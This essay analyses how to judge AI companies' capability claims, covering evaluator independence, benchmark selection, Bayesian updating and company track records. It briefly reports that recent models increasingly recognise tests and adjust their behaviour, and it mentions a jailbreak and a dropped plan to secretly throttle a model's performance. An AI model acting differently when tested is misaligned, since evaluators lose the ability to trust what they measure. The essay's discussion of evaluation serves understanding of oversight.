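The audience can also change what a company emphasises. Soon after Fable 5's release, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for foreign nationals, and Anthropic disabled both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone in response. The company believed officials had learned of a jailbreak, but said the demonstration it had seen uncovered only a few minor, previously known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic was stressing in June how ordinary these results were, after stressing in April how far its model surpassed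 others. The two statements can both be true, since they concern different tasks, but each served the company's interests at the time.

### What a warning tells a rival

In Ding's model, advanced laboratories warn less often because they have more to lose if a rival speeds up. The model also shows how much the rival should infer from a warning. It assumes that the warning proves the danger but contains no other information about the laboratory's progress.

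In Ding's example, a laboratory with verified evidence of a danger gains 4 by publishing it, partly because defenders then reduce the risk of an accident that would also hurt the laboratory. It loses between 0 and 12 by checking and preparing the evidence, with every value equally likely. The rival responds to about 61% of warnings by speeding up its research. When it does, an advanced laboratory loses another 3, because it has a valuable lead, while a less advanced one loses 1. An advanced laboratory therefore expects to lose about 1.82 (0.61 × 3) from the rival's response and publishes only if it would lose less than 2.18 from preparation, which happens 18% of the time. A less advanced one publishes if it would lose less than 3.39 from preparation, which happens 28% of the time.

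Suppose 1,000 laboratories have a dangerous finding, and 700 of them are advanced.

| | Advanced laboratories | Other laboratories | Share that are advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have a dangerous finding | 700 | 300 | 70% |
| Publish a warning | 127 | 85 | 60% |
| Stay silent | 573 | 215 | 73% |

If somebody published findings picked at random, the rival should put the chance that the laboratory is advanced at 70%. If the laboratory volunteers a warning, the rival should put it at 60%, because advanced laboratories stay silent more often.

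The 61% figure comes from the rival's own calculation. Speeding up is worthwhile only if the other laboratory is at least 60% likely to be advanced. If the rival sped up after every warning, only 8% of advanced laboratories and 25% of the others would publish one. A laboratory that published a warning would then be 44% likely to be advanced, and speeding up would be a mistake. If the rival never sped up, both kinds would publish equally often, the likelihood would be 70%, and the rival would be missing an opportunity. If the rival speeds up after 61% of warnings, the likelihood is 60% and the two choices are equally good.

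Even after the discount, a warning in this example raises the rival's estimate of the chance that a laboratory is advanced from 22% to 60%. The starting figure is low because most laboratories have no dangerous finding, and few of those are advanced. The discount therefore doesn't mean that a laboratory that issues a warning is probably behind.

Ding also considers rewarding laboratories for warning. If the gain from publishing rises from 4 to 7, a third of the advanced laboratories and half of the others publish, but the rival now speeds up every time. In his example, the extra haste outweighs the benefit to defenders, and an accident becomes more likely than if nobody could warn at all. Letting laboratories also report privately to defenders works better. The rival then speeds up after only about 8% of public warnings, although its estimate after a public warning is still 60%.

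Ding chose these numbers to illustrate the theory, and nobody has measured how often laboratories suppress dangerous findings. Ding's model also fits Mythos Preview imperfectly, because Anthropic published performance figures along with its warning. Competitors therefore did not have to guess at its progress. Ding notes that public records can't show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's plans. OpenAI expanded its programme for trusted cybersecurity users soon afterwards, but that programme had existed since February.

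### The cryptography statement

The joint statement of December 2026 is closer to Ding's case, because it confirmed a danger but gave no measure of how good the unreleased models were. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. They had told the US government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They also withheld the dates of discovery, so readers could not learn which company had found the weaknesses first.

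The companies' decision to speak was only partly voluntary. On 2 December, three days before the companies identified themselves, US agencies revealed that American companies had made such discoveries. Ding's discount applies when laboratories choose whether to warn. If the government would have revealed the findings anyway, the advanced laboratories could not have stayed silent, and the case is closer to random publication. An observer should therefore discount the progress that the findings imply somewhat less than after a purely voluntary warning.

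The best-supported claim is that the weaknesses exist. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the discovery, and it had little reason to advertise two American companies. Its confirmation would be weaker evidence if it relied on American briefings instead of checking the mathematics itself, but even then it would have risked its reputation by endorsing a false claim.

Official accounts of the danger differed. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that three US agencies found no immediate and widespread threat, while a separate notice from one of them, the National Security Agency, called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Both could be right, because secrets that must be kept for 20 years need protection against attacks that nobody can carry out yet, while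 a bank payment made today mostly doesn't.

Repeated reassurance from the companies and the US government is weaker evidence than it seems. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that officials and the laboratories coordinated their statements to calm fears after a week of conflicting warnings. Coordinated statements count as roughly one piece of evidence, however many people make them. The British assessment adds more because it came from another government, though one closely allied with the US.

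The companies' plans are more informative than their wording. Both now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that the weaknesses could lead to practical attacks within a few years. If the companies would hurry like this 60% of the time when that is true and 30% of the time when it is not (both figures are invented), the likelihood ratio is 2 and the chance rises to 46%. A higher ratio would be hard to justify, because the government had told everyone to move faster and the companies would have looked foolish for ignoring this advice. The move is also still a promise, which outsiders can't check until the new systems are running.

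### How much to infer from silence

If laboratories often keep dangerous findings private, a lack of announcements is weak evidence that a capability doesn't exist. In Ding's example, a laboratory's silence lowers the chance that it is advanced only slightly, from 22% to 20%, and the chance that it has a dangerous finding from 20% to about 16%.

How strongly silence counts against a capability depends on how likely it is that a company with the capability would have announced it by now. The table starts from a 50% chance that the capability exists and assumes that nobody announces a capability that doesn't exist.

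| Chance that the company would have announced it | Chance that it exists, given silence |
|---|---|
| 20% | 44% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 9% |

The bottom row fits an ordinary selling point, such as better coding, which a company would normally advertise as soon as customers could use it. The top row fits a new way of attacking widely used software. The argument that silence reveals bad results therefore applies mainly to selling points.

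Companies can also make a released model look weaker than it is. Someone who tested Fable 5 on dangerous cybersecurity tasks would often have been testing Opus 4.8, because the safeguards passed such requests to it. The user could find out about this switch. According to Stratechery, Anthropic at first planned to reduce Fable 5's performance on requests that involved building advanced AI models, without telling the user. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. An outside researcher testing the model's ability to do AI research might have recorded a low score and never learned why. Anthropic dropped the plan after criticism and made the switch visible.

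Outside tests can understate a model's abilities too, even when everyone is honest. The British institute limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task when it estimates how long a hacking task they can handle, so that results stay comparable over time. It says this limit understates what they can do. Outside testers also don't always get access to restricted models. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* describes a report that Anthropic did not let the institute test that model before its limited release in September, although comparable American organisations did get access. The absence of British results at launch was therefore not evidence that tests would have found nothing.

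In dangerous fields, publication can favour the weaker results. Anthropic published its harmless July attacks on HAWK and a cut-down version of AES, but it and OpenAI are keeping the methods behind their December findings secret. Someone who judged the models' skill only from attacks published in full would have seen only the harmless ones.

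## Checking evidence the announcer does not control

A company can choose its tasks, settings and wording, but it can't decide whether a proof is valid or whether a model works on someone else's computer. Readers can use this kind of evidence without guessing at the company's motives. Most claims rest on weaker evidence, such as a test by an outsider who saw only what the company let them see. The table ranks six kinds of evidence, starting with the hardest to fake or select.

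| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-checked proof | The theorem is true as written | Attempts, computing, human help and practical use |
| Output that anyone can test | It works on the tasks people try | How the company produced it |
| Held-out test run by outsiders | The model can answer questions its developer hadn't seen | Whether those questions resemble the reader's work |
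| Outside test with limited access | The model can do at least this much | How much more it can do, and what the company didn't share |
| Chosen partners' testimony | Somebody found the model useful | How many others were disappointed |
| The company's own figures | What the company will commit to in public | Selection, settings and mistakes |

The order reflects how far a reader can trust the evidence, not how relevant it is. A theorem won't help a hospital find out whether a model can summarise patients' notes, but a frank remark from another hospital that uses the model might.

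### What a checked proof settles

Multiplying two n-by-n matrices (square tables of numbers) the obvious way takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs only about n^2.81 operations. Mathematicians use ω (omega) for the smallest exponent that any method can approach. Decades of work had lowered the upper limit on ω to about 2.371, and many researchers expected the true value to be 2. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes an AI-generated proof, published by OpenAI on 24 November 2026, that ω is exactly 9/4, or 2.25.

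In October OpenAI proved that matrix multiplication methods with an exponent of 9/4 exist, and in November it proved that no method can have a lower exponent. Several outsiders have since re-proved the October result. OpenAI's October proof did not construct a method, but *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gives an explicit algorithm, and *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) gives another.

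Pass's algorithm works like Strassen's on a much larger scale. Strassen cut each matrix into four blocks and found a way to multiply them with seven block products instead of eight. Repeating the trick inside every block gives an exponent of log₂7, or about 2.81. Pass constructs larger identities of the same kind, which depend on a whole number c and can reach any exponent above

(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

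With c at 10 this is 2.367, just below the old record. With c at 100 it is 2.261, and as c grows it approaches 2.25. Anyone with a calculator can confirm these numbers, and a specialist can check the rest without trusting OpenAI. Pass started from a lemma in OpenAI's paper, so this work checked the discovery but did not reproduce it independently.

OpenAI also supplied a Lean proof that the exponent is 9/4. A tool called Comparator checks that a Lean proof establishes a given statement and uses only Lean's three standard axioms, but that statement may differ from what the company announced. For instance, OpenAI's paper allows division, but its formal version does not. This difference matters little, because Strassen showed in 1973 that removing division leaves the exponent unchanged over infinite number systems. A mismatch mattered more for the Navier–Stokes result, where The Next Web's *OpenAI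 publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* found the published proof narrower than the announcement.

Formal checking also helps readers judge how much to trust different results from the same company. Maier reports that OpenAI withdrew three algebraic geometry papers in October because of a sign error. It had not formalised any of them. Readers can therefore be almost certain of the formalised theorems in OpenAI's collection, but should be somewhat less sure of the others.

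Even a perfect proof doesn't show how often the model failed. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to ten mathematical problems on which nobody had made progress for at least a decade. It said that each had cost less than $2,000, but Willison (2026) pointed out that it hadn't said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. If OpenAI tried only those ten, the model solved all of them for under $20,000 in total, but if it tried 200, the model solved 5% of them and each solution effectively cost up to $40,000.

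A list of problems chosen by outsiders removes this doubt. In February OpenAI had run a model on all ten problems of First Proof, a challenge set by leading mathematicians (*Our First Proof submissions*, 2026). Readers could count the failures, but needed experts to judge each attempt. With a fixed list and computer checking, readers would know the success rate and could be certain of each success.

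A proof also doesn't show that a result is useful. Pass calls the new algorithm "galactic", meaning that it would be worth using only for matrices far larger than anyone will ever multiply. The theorem is strong evidence of mathematical ability, but it won't make training an AI model cheaper.

### The disputed enzyme discovery

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes. Nobody yet knew what the system did. Anthropic claimed that the system exists, that it was new to science, and that Claude had found it largely by itself.

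CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reported that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had done doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

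If Mestre is right, two groups found the system, so it is more likely to be real. It would also mean that Anthropic's agents weren't the first to find it, even if they worked independently. Mestre has an interest in saying so, since his team would like credit for the discovery. But he did not make the more damaging accusation, which makes his account somewhat more believable.

Anthropic replied that it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't read them, according to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). If that is accurate, the Copenhagen work did not reach the agents through either route. The reply doesn't show how much people helped, though. Biologists might have told the agents which kinds of genes to examine, or picked the one interesting candidate from hundreds of dull ones. The agents worked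 for about 20,000 hours in total, roughly ten years of full-time work for one person, but a short hint at the start could have determined where they spent those hours.

Other biologists can test the enzymes, so they will eventually learn what the system does. To judge how much guidance Claude had, they would need records that Anthropic holds: the original instructions, the later messages from staff, and the full list of candidates with a note of who chose among them. Until outsiders see those records, the announcement is good evidence that Claude can help find such systems but weak evidence that it can do so alone.

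### METR's tests of Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1

METR is a nonprofit that studies whether developers might lose control of their most advanced AI systems. It often tests models before release, so its name makes a launch seem more credible. Its short reports show how much an outside test depends on the access the developer gives.

In June 2026, METR evaluated Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks (METR, 2026). The model generally beat an early version of Mythos Preview and solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve, but it sometimes misread subtle instructions. On a separate, open-ended research task, it showed poor judgment about which measures of success to focus on and which information mattered.

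METR had hoped the tasks would quickly reveal the limit of the model's abilities, but they were too easy. It concluded that the results were "consistent with" a roughly on-trend advance, and that a small amount of extra information from Anthropic supported this view. The results are strong evidence that Mythos 5 was not below the trend, but much weaker evidence that it was not above it, because a far better model would also have done well on such easy tasks. METR thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but said it would need more time, tests and information to give a more confident answer.

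In September METR (2026) received more information about Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic supplied the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview a staff member. METR also had ten business days of access to the model, including its visible reasoning. It used that time to run a few tests, including an open-ended research task called Sunlight and a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. METR said these tests complemented its main sources, which were Anthropic's information and METR's own earlier work on trends.

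The report opens with a note on independence, which the June report lacks. METR worked under an unpaid agreement and wrote the first draft. Anthropic could review and edit the text, and METR approved the final version. Anthropic's review is a reasonable way to catch errors, but it also lets the company soften the wording.

Anthropic wrote in the model's system card that the model's effect on its research was in line with current trends and that METR's testing had produced findings "consistent with this assessment". METR's agreement adds less evidence than an independent assessment would, because METR had relied heavily on Anthropic's figures. Suppose, using invented numbers, that those figures are three times as likely if the model is on trend as if it is far above trend, and that the results of METR's own tests are 1.5 times as likely. Together, the figures and test results are 4.5 times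 as likely if the model is on trend, which raises a 50% probability that it is on trend to 82%. A reader who treated Anthropic's and METR's assessments as separate evidence would count Anthropic's figures twice, multiplying 3 by 4.5 and reaching 93%.

These short reports also have a limited purpose. Later in September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 for another ten business days and said it was not checking whether Anthropic had complied with its own safety thresholds. A report's conclusions may also be older than its publication date. In November, METR (2026) published its view that Mythos 5.2 was a "substantial step" above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, which it had reached by 23 September.

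### What deeper access added

Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The team interviewed about 15 employees and saw internal data on benchmarks, computing and staffing. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

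This doesn't contradict the June conclusion that Mythos 5 was roughly on trend. The faster pace began in late 2025, so a model could match the trend of recent months and still be well above the trend of earlier years. A reader who sees "on trend" should check which period the trend covers.

Access also let METR compare Anthropic's private and public statements. Anthropic's public report in August described the speed-up that AI gave its research as significant but short of a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below a twofold speed-up and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The public statement described the central estimate accurately but left out how close it was to a doubling.

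METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so the public could not follow most of the reasoning. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR remained free to publish its main conclusions about risk. For an outsider, those conclusions are expert testimony that is better informed than the ten-day tests but just as hard to check.

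### Tied on an index, 17 points apart at work

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In 2026, Epoch also began giving models work that its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and grading the results by the standards it applies to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the lead with an average score of 65%.

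*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found a gap between the next pair of models. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% in November and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's index. None of the six models tested met Epoch's standard for an employee on any task. A model can have a high average and still miss that standard, because a research report that contains most of the right elements may be unusable if it misses the main finding. The models often struggled to pick out key findings, and they preferred their own output to better human work.

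An index can hide such differences because it averages strengths and weaknesses. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the earlier GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch's index and Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software engineering alone, Fable led 167 to 164. Astra's lead in mathematics is little help to a company that uses a model to write software.

Some outside tests favour the other company. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology, but rates it poor at software engineering. Epoch's tasks come from a single research organisation. The two results could both be right, and a buyer should give more weight to the test that more closely resembles their intended work.

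### Public access, partners and company figures

Once a company releases a model, outsiders don't need its permission to test it. In July 2026, users complained that Claude Fable 5 had become less capable. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) recounts that an outside testing group took one day to find that the model was the same but its safeguards were passing the hardest tasks to the weaker Opus 4.8. Public testing can therefore be fast and precise, but it measures the product people receive. Safeguards against cyberattacks made Fable 5.1 score 5.1 points lower on a coding benchmark than Mythos 5.1, which is the same model under another name.

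Before a release, the public often has to rely on people the company has chosen. The business professor Ethan Mollick used Fable 5.2 before its launch and called it "almost" an artificial general intelligence in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026). His account is more useful than most endorsements because he defined the term, described where the model fell short and printed a prompt that others could try. Customers' testimonials on a launch page are usually weaker evidence. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) described those for Fable 5.2 as written by AI, though more substantial than earlier ones. A company that gives a model to 50 partners can fill the page with ten favorable comments even if only ten of them liked it.

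The company's own figures come last because outsiders often can't catch even innocent errors in them. On 25 June Anthropic (2026) corrected its system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The card had described a grading change that Anthropic hadn't yet made when it ran the published tests, and outsiders probably wouldn't have noticed. The correction is a modest reason to trust Anthropic's other figures, since a company that wanted to mislead could have kept quiet.

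### Shopping for a favourable tester

Honest evaluations can still mislead the public if the company chooses which ones people see. Credit ratings had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis. In *Ratings shopping and asset complexity*, Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) modelled sellers of financial assets who could obtain several ratings and disclose only the best. In their model, the published ratings were too high on average, even though every agency's estimate was unbiased.

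The bias depends on how much the agencies disagree. They give similar ratings to simple assets, so the seller gains little by shopping around. When assets become complex, the ratings differ more and the best one may be far too high. Skreta and Veldkamp used this to explain why inflated ratings became a problem only recently, although sellers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s.

The correction for picking the best of several benchmark scores applies here too. The best of five independent results is 1.16σ too high on average, where σ is now the standard deviation of the testers' errors. On a test with clear answers, σ might be 1 point, so the best of five would be only about 1 point too high. For something as vague as research ability, σ might be 10 points, and the best of five would be almost 12 points too high. More competition among testers increases this bias, because each new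 tester gives the company another result to choose from.

AI companies can pick the tester whose published methods suit their model, or give early access to one group and not another, so they rarely need to buy five complete evaluations. As a remedy, Skreta and Veldkamp considered letting investors order the ratings. This reduces the bias, but they found it could make the market for information collapse.

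Payment can influence evaluators too. Skreta and Veldkamp quote Tom McGuire, a former head of the rating agency Moody's, who said that banks paid an agency only if it delivered the rating they wanted, and could try a competitor if it didn't. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment for its 11-week study, though Anthropic let METR use Anthropic's models for free. But payment doesn't prove bias. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, and Epoch still published a score for o3 far below the one OpenAI had advertised.

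Access may matter more to an evaluator than money, since a company it offends could refuse to let it test the next model. Suppose a tester finds serious flaws in 80% of the models that have them and never reports flaws that don't exist. A favourable review is five times as likely for a sound model as for a flawed one (100% compared with 20%). If the tester keeps quiet about half of the flawed models it identifies, 60% of flawed models get a favourable review, and a sound model is only about 1.7 times as likely to get one.

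METR depended on Anthropic for access, so it had no reason to invent flaws, and its criticism of the company deserves full weight. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold. METR's willingness to publish that criticism despite its dependence also makes its milder conclusions more believable.

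Independent evaluation also can't prevent a model from recognising a test and adjusting its behaviour. Anthropic's recent models have done this increasingly often, as cheema notes.

### What an independence statement should answer

The word "independent" can describe anything from a stranger with a downloaded model to a contractor whose client edits the report. A useful statement would answer these questions:

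1. Who chose the tester, and did the company ask anyone else to evaluate the same model?
2. What did the tester receive, including money, free computing and early access?
3. Which version did the tester use, for how long, and with what limits?
4. Which conclusions depend on information from the company?
5. Could the company edit, delay or block the report, and what did it change?
6. When did the testing end, and has the company altered the model since?
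7. What result would have led the tester to a different conclusion?

In its September note on Mythos 5.1, METR addresses payment and discloses that Anthropic could edit the text. A list of the edits would help readers further, because an edit could correct a number or soften a verdict. METR's October assessment includes a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The table lets readers see where METR is asking them to take its word, though they can't weigh the redacted evidence themselves.

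## Turning an announcement into a probability

A probability is more useful than the impression that a company is ahead or exaggerating, which is what many readers take from a launch article. A reader can compare a probability with the stakes of a decision and find out later whether it was too high or too low. Working one out takes five steps.

1. Write the claim so that it can be proved wrong.
2. Estimate how likely it was before the announcement, using the existing trend. This is the prior.
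3. Estimate how likely the announcement was if the claim is true, and if it is false.
4. Update the prior with Bayes' rule.
5. Name the next evidence that would matter, and work out what each possible result would do to the probability.

### Writing the claim and setting the prior

Suppose a company shows off a coding agent that "works like a senior engineer". That claim is too vague to prove wrong. A testable version might be that the agent customers can buy by 1 June will complete at least half of a set of unseen software tasks without help, where each task would take a skilled engineer about 40 hours. This version specifies the product, date, tasks, success rate and amount of help.

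The prior should come from data that existed before the announcement. Suppose (the numbers here are invented) that four months ago the best model could complete half of all 16-hour tasks, and that this length has been doubling every four months. A new model exactly on trend would now manage 32 hours, so the company's claim is 25% above the trend. If three of the last ten leading models beat the trend by that much, the prior is 30%.

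Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in a METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. If a test has become too easy for the best models, its last few scores will understate the trend, and a prior based on them will be too low.

### A worked example

The company releases a video of its agent completing one 40-hour task. The reader thinks a company with the ability would produce such a video 90% of the time. A company without it might manage one 50% of the time, since it could pick a favourable task and try repeatedly. The prior odds are 3 to 7, so

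new odds = 3/7 × 0.9/0.5 = 0.77

which is a probability of about 44%. It is easy to jump to 90% instead, by confusing the chance of seeing the video if the ability is real with the chance that the ability is real after seeing the video.

The next evidence to look for is a held-out test run by outsiders. If the agent would pass 80% of the time with the ability and 10% of the time without it, a pass multiplies the odds by 8 and raises the probability to about 86%. A failure would lower it to about 15%. The test is worth waiting for because either result would change the estimate substantially.

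The company may not let anyone run the test. Suppose three months pass without outside access, which would happen 40% of the time if the ability is real and 80% of the time if it isn't. The odds halve, and the probability falls from 44% to about 28%, slightly below the prior. The reader should lower the estimate gradually over the three months instead of dropping it 16 points at the end. If the chance of access arriving, given none so far, is the same each month, the probability should be about 38% after one month and 33% after two.

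### Which estimate matters most

All these inputs are guesses, so it helps to vary them one at a time. The table shows the resulting probability after the video and a passed test, which was 86% with the original numbers.

| Input | Original value | Less favourable value | More favourable value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 30% | 10%: result 62% | 50%: result 94% |
| Chance of the video if the ability is real | 0.9 | 0.7: result 83% | 1.0: result 87% |
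| Chance of the video if it isn't | 0.5 | 0.8: result 79% | 0.3: result 91% |
| Chance of passing if the ability is real | 0.8 | 0.6: result 82% | 0.95: result 88% |
| Chance of passing if it isn't | 0.1 | 0.4: result 61% | 0.02: result 97% |

The estimate depends most on the chance that an agent without the ability would pass the test, and almost as much on the prior. The probabilities that assume the ability is real have little effect. A reader with an hour to spare should therefore use it to find out whether the developer could have seen the questions, because a leak could easily raise the chance of passing without the ability from 0.1 to 0.4.

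Uncertainty about several inputs can add up to a wide range of final probabilities. A prior of 10% and a leaky test give only 29%, while a prior of 50% and a very strict test give 99%. Two sensible people can therefore watch the same video, read the same test result and still disagree. They will make more progress by comparing their inputs than by arguing about the video.

### Counting each piece of evidence once

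On 18 November 2026, OpenAI reported that its agents had completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reported these figures within two days. Both rely on OpenAI's measurements, so together they count as one piece of evidence that the figures are right.

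Counting articles about the same demonstration as separate evidence can cause a large error. In the worked example, the video has a likelihood ratio of 1.8. A reader who saw five articles about it and applied that ratio for each one would go from 30% to 89%, instead of 44%. An article adds evidence only if it would probably have been different had the claim been false, for example because the reporter tried the agent or talked to customers who had.

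Coverage can still help a reader interpret a claim. The Rundown AI points out that the mix of tasks researchers gave the agents changed between March and October. EconoTimes notes that success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. If those were the only two kinds of task and their success rates stayed the same, increasing monitoring from 10% to 40% of the work would raise the overall success rate from 30% to 47% with no improvement in the agents. Some of OpenAI's reported gain may have come from such a shift, though researchers may also have delegated different work because the agents had become better at it.

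Two tests can also overlap. If outsiders test an agent on tasks similar to those in the company's video, a pass partly repeats what the video showed, so the pass should have a likelihood ratio lower than 8.

### Keeping a record for each company

Some readers protect themselves by discounting everything a company says by the same amount. OpenAI's record shows why this fails.

| Model and test | OpenAI's figure | Outsiders' figure | Likely reason for the gap |
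|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini on FrontierMath | 32% | 11% | Computing or scaffold |
| o3 on FrontierMath | Over 25% | About 10% | Different model, more computing |
| GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | 99.9% | 62.7% | Harness |

Someone who had learned from o3 to cut OpenAI's scores by 60% would have expected Astra to score 40% on ARC-AGI-3, far below even the outsiders' figure. The right discount for customers who use OpenAI's features was zero, because outsiders got the same score using those features. A flat discount makes no sense for the Navier–Stokes proof, which is either valid or not. It also doesn't reward companies for being accurate.

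A useful record has one row for each claim. Each row should give the date and exact wording, the test conditions, the company's figure, and outsiders' figures both under the same conditions and for the product people can buy. The two outside figures often differ, as they did for Astra. The record should also include claims that nobody has checked. Outsiders are more likely to check claims that look suspicious, so a record of only checked claims may make a company seem less reliable than it is.

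Corrections belong in the record too. One day after publishing its mathematics collection in October, OpenAI revised 14 papers, in addition to the three it withdrew, according to The Rundown AI. The revisions are evidence against the accuracy of OpenAI's first drafts, but also evidence that it is willing to admit mistakes.

Short records need caution. A simple rule, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised, is to add one success and one failure to the real ones:

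estimated reliability = (claims that held up + 1) / (claims checked + 2)

A company with one checked claim that held up gets 67%, not 100%. A company with 50 checked claims, 40 of which held up, gets 79%. These percentages already describe claims the company chose to announce, so a reader who starts from one shouldn't adjust it again merely because the company made an announcement.

Public records of forecasts have similar problems. By August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had logged 12 predictions by prominent people and settled five. Only one had come true, that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. But the site picks the "loudest" predictions, and five is a small sample. Forecasters who are right half the time would still have about a 19% chance of getting at most one of five predictions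 right. The site also marks a prediction as "missed" whether it comes true three months late or never comes true.

### OpenAI's automated researcher

Promises with a date need separate treatment because the product can be late, or the company can announce success after making the goal easier. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would have an AI assistant working at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and a stronger automated researcher by March 2028, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*.

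On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company had met its goal of building an automated research intern, which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that OpenAI had itself set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the assessment.

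By that definition, OpenAI probably met its goal. The definition sets no minimum success rate and allows people to help. OpenAI disclosed that, over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. Someone who had imagined an intern that could usually work alone for days would reach a different verdict. In October, agents working without help completed 35% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13% in March. Neither set of published success rates covers tasks of several days.

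OpenAI reported that its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. As eWeek explains, that figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed experiment adds as much to the total as one that spends eight hours on a successful one.

Nobody can show that OpenAI moved the goalposts, because "intern-level" never had a fixed meaning. To avoid the same argument in 2028, a reader should write down a definition now. OpenAI says it is aiming for an automated researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment under human supervision. A question that outsiders could resolve might read:

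*By 31 March 2028, will an OpenAI system complete at least 10 of 20 AI research projects that it has not seen before, each of which would take a skilled researcher at least four weeks?*

The rules for settling the question matter as much as the question itself. Outsiders choose the projects, and three researchers who don't work for OpenAI judge the results. People may set the goals and approve spending, but may not suggest ideas or fix mistakes. If nobody runs the test, the question is void, because not running a test is different from failing it.

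The wording also has to specify the measure, because companies use different ones. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic weights tasks by how long people would take to do them, relies partly on Claude's own ratings, and counts Claude as leading when it completes most of a task from a broad prompt. The 26% can't be compared with OpenAI's 46%, which is a success rate on tasks that researchers chose to delegate.

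A second question, whether OpenAI will say by the same date that it has met the goal, makes it possible to tell a delay from a redefinition of the goal. The probabilities in the table are invented.

| OpenAI says it succeeded | The system passes the test | Probability | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 35% | OpenAI kept its promise |
| Yes | No | 30% | OpenAI used an easier definition |
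| No | Yes | 5% | OpenAI was cautious, or wanted secrecy |
| No | No | 30% | The researcher is late, or will never arrive |

With these numbers, there is a 65% chance that OpenAI will announce success but only a 40% chance that the system will pass. If the announcement comes, the reader would put the chance that the system can pass at 54% (35/65). OpenAI could use an easier definition in good faith, since the reader's definition may be stricter than anything OpenAI had in mind.

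A reader can allow for delay by also estimating the probability for later dates. Suppose the chance of passing is 40% by March 2028 and 60% by the end of 2029. If the system has not passed by March 2028, the chance that it will pass by the end of 2029 drops from 60% to 33%, because 20 of the remaining 60 percentage points fall in that period. Missing the date makes success less likely, but it doesn't show that the company has made no real progress, since ordinary software is often late too.

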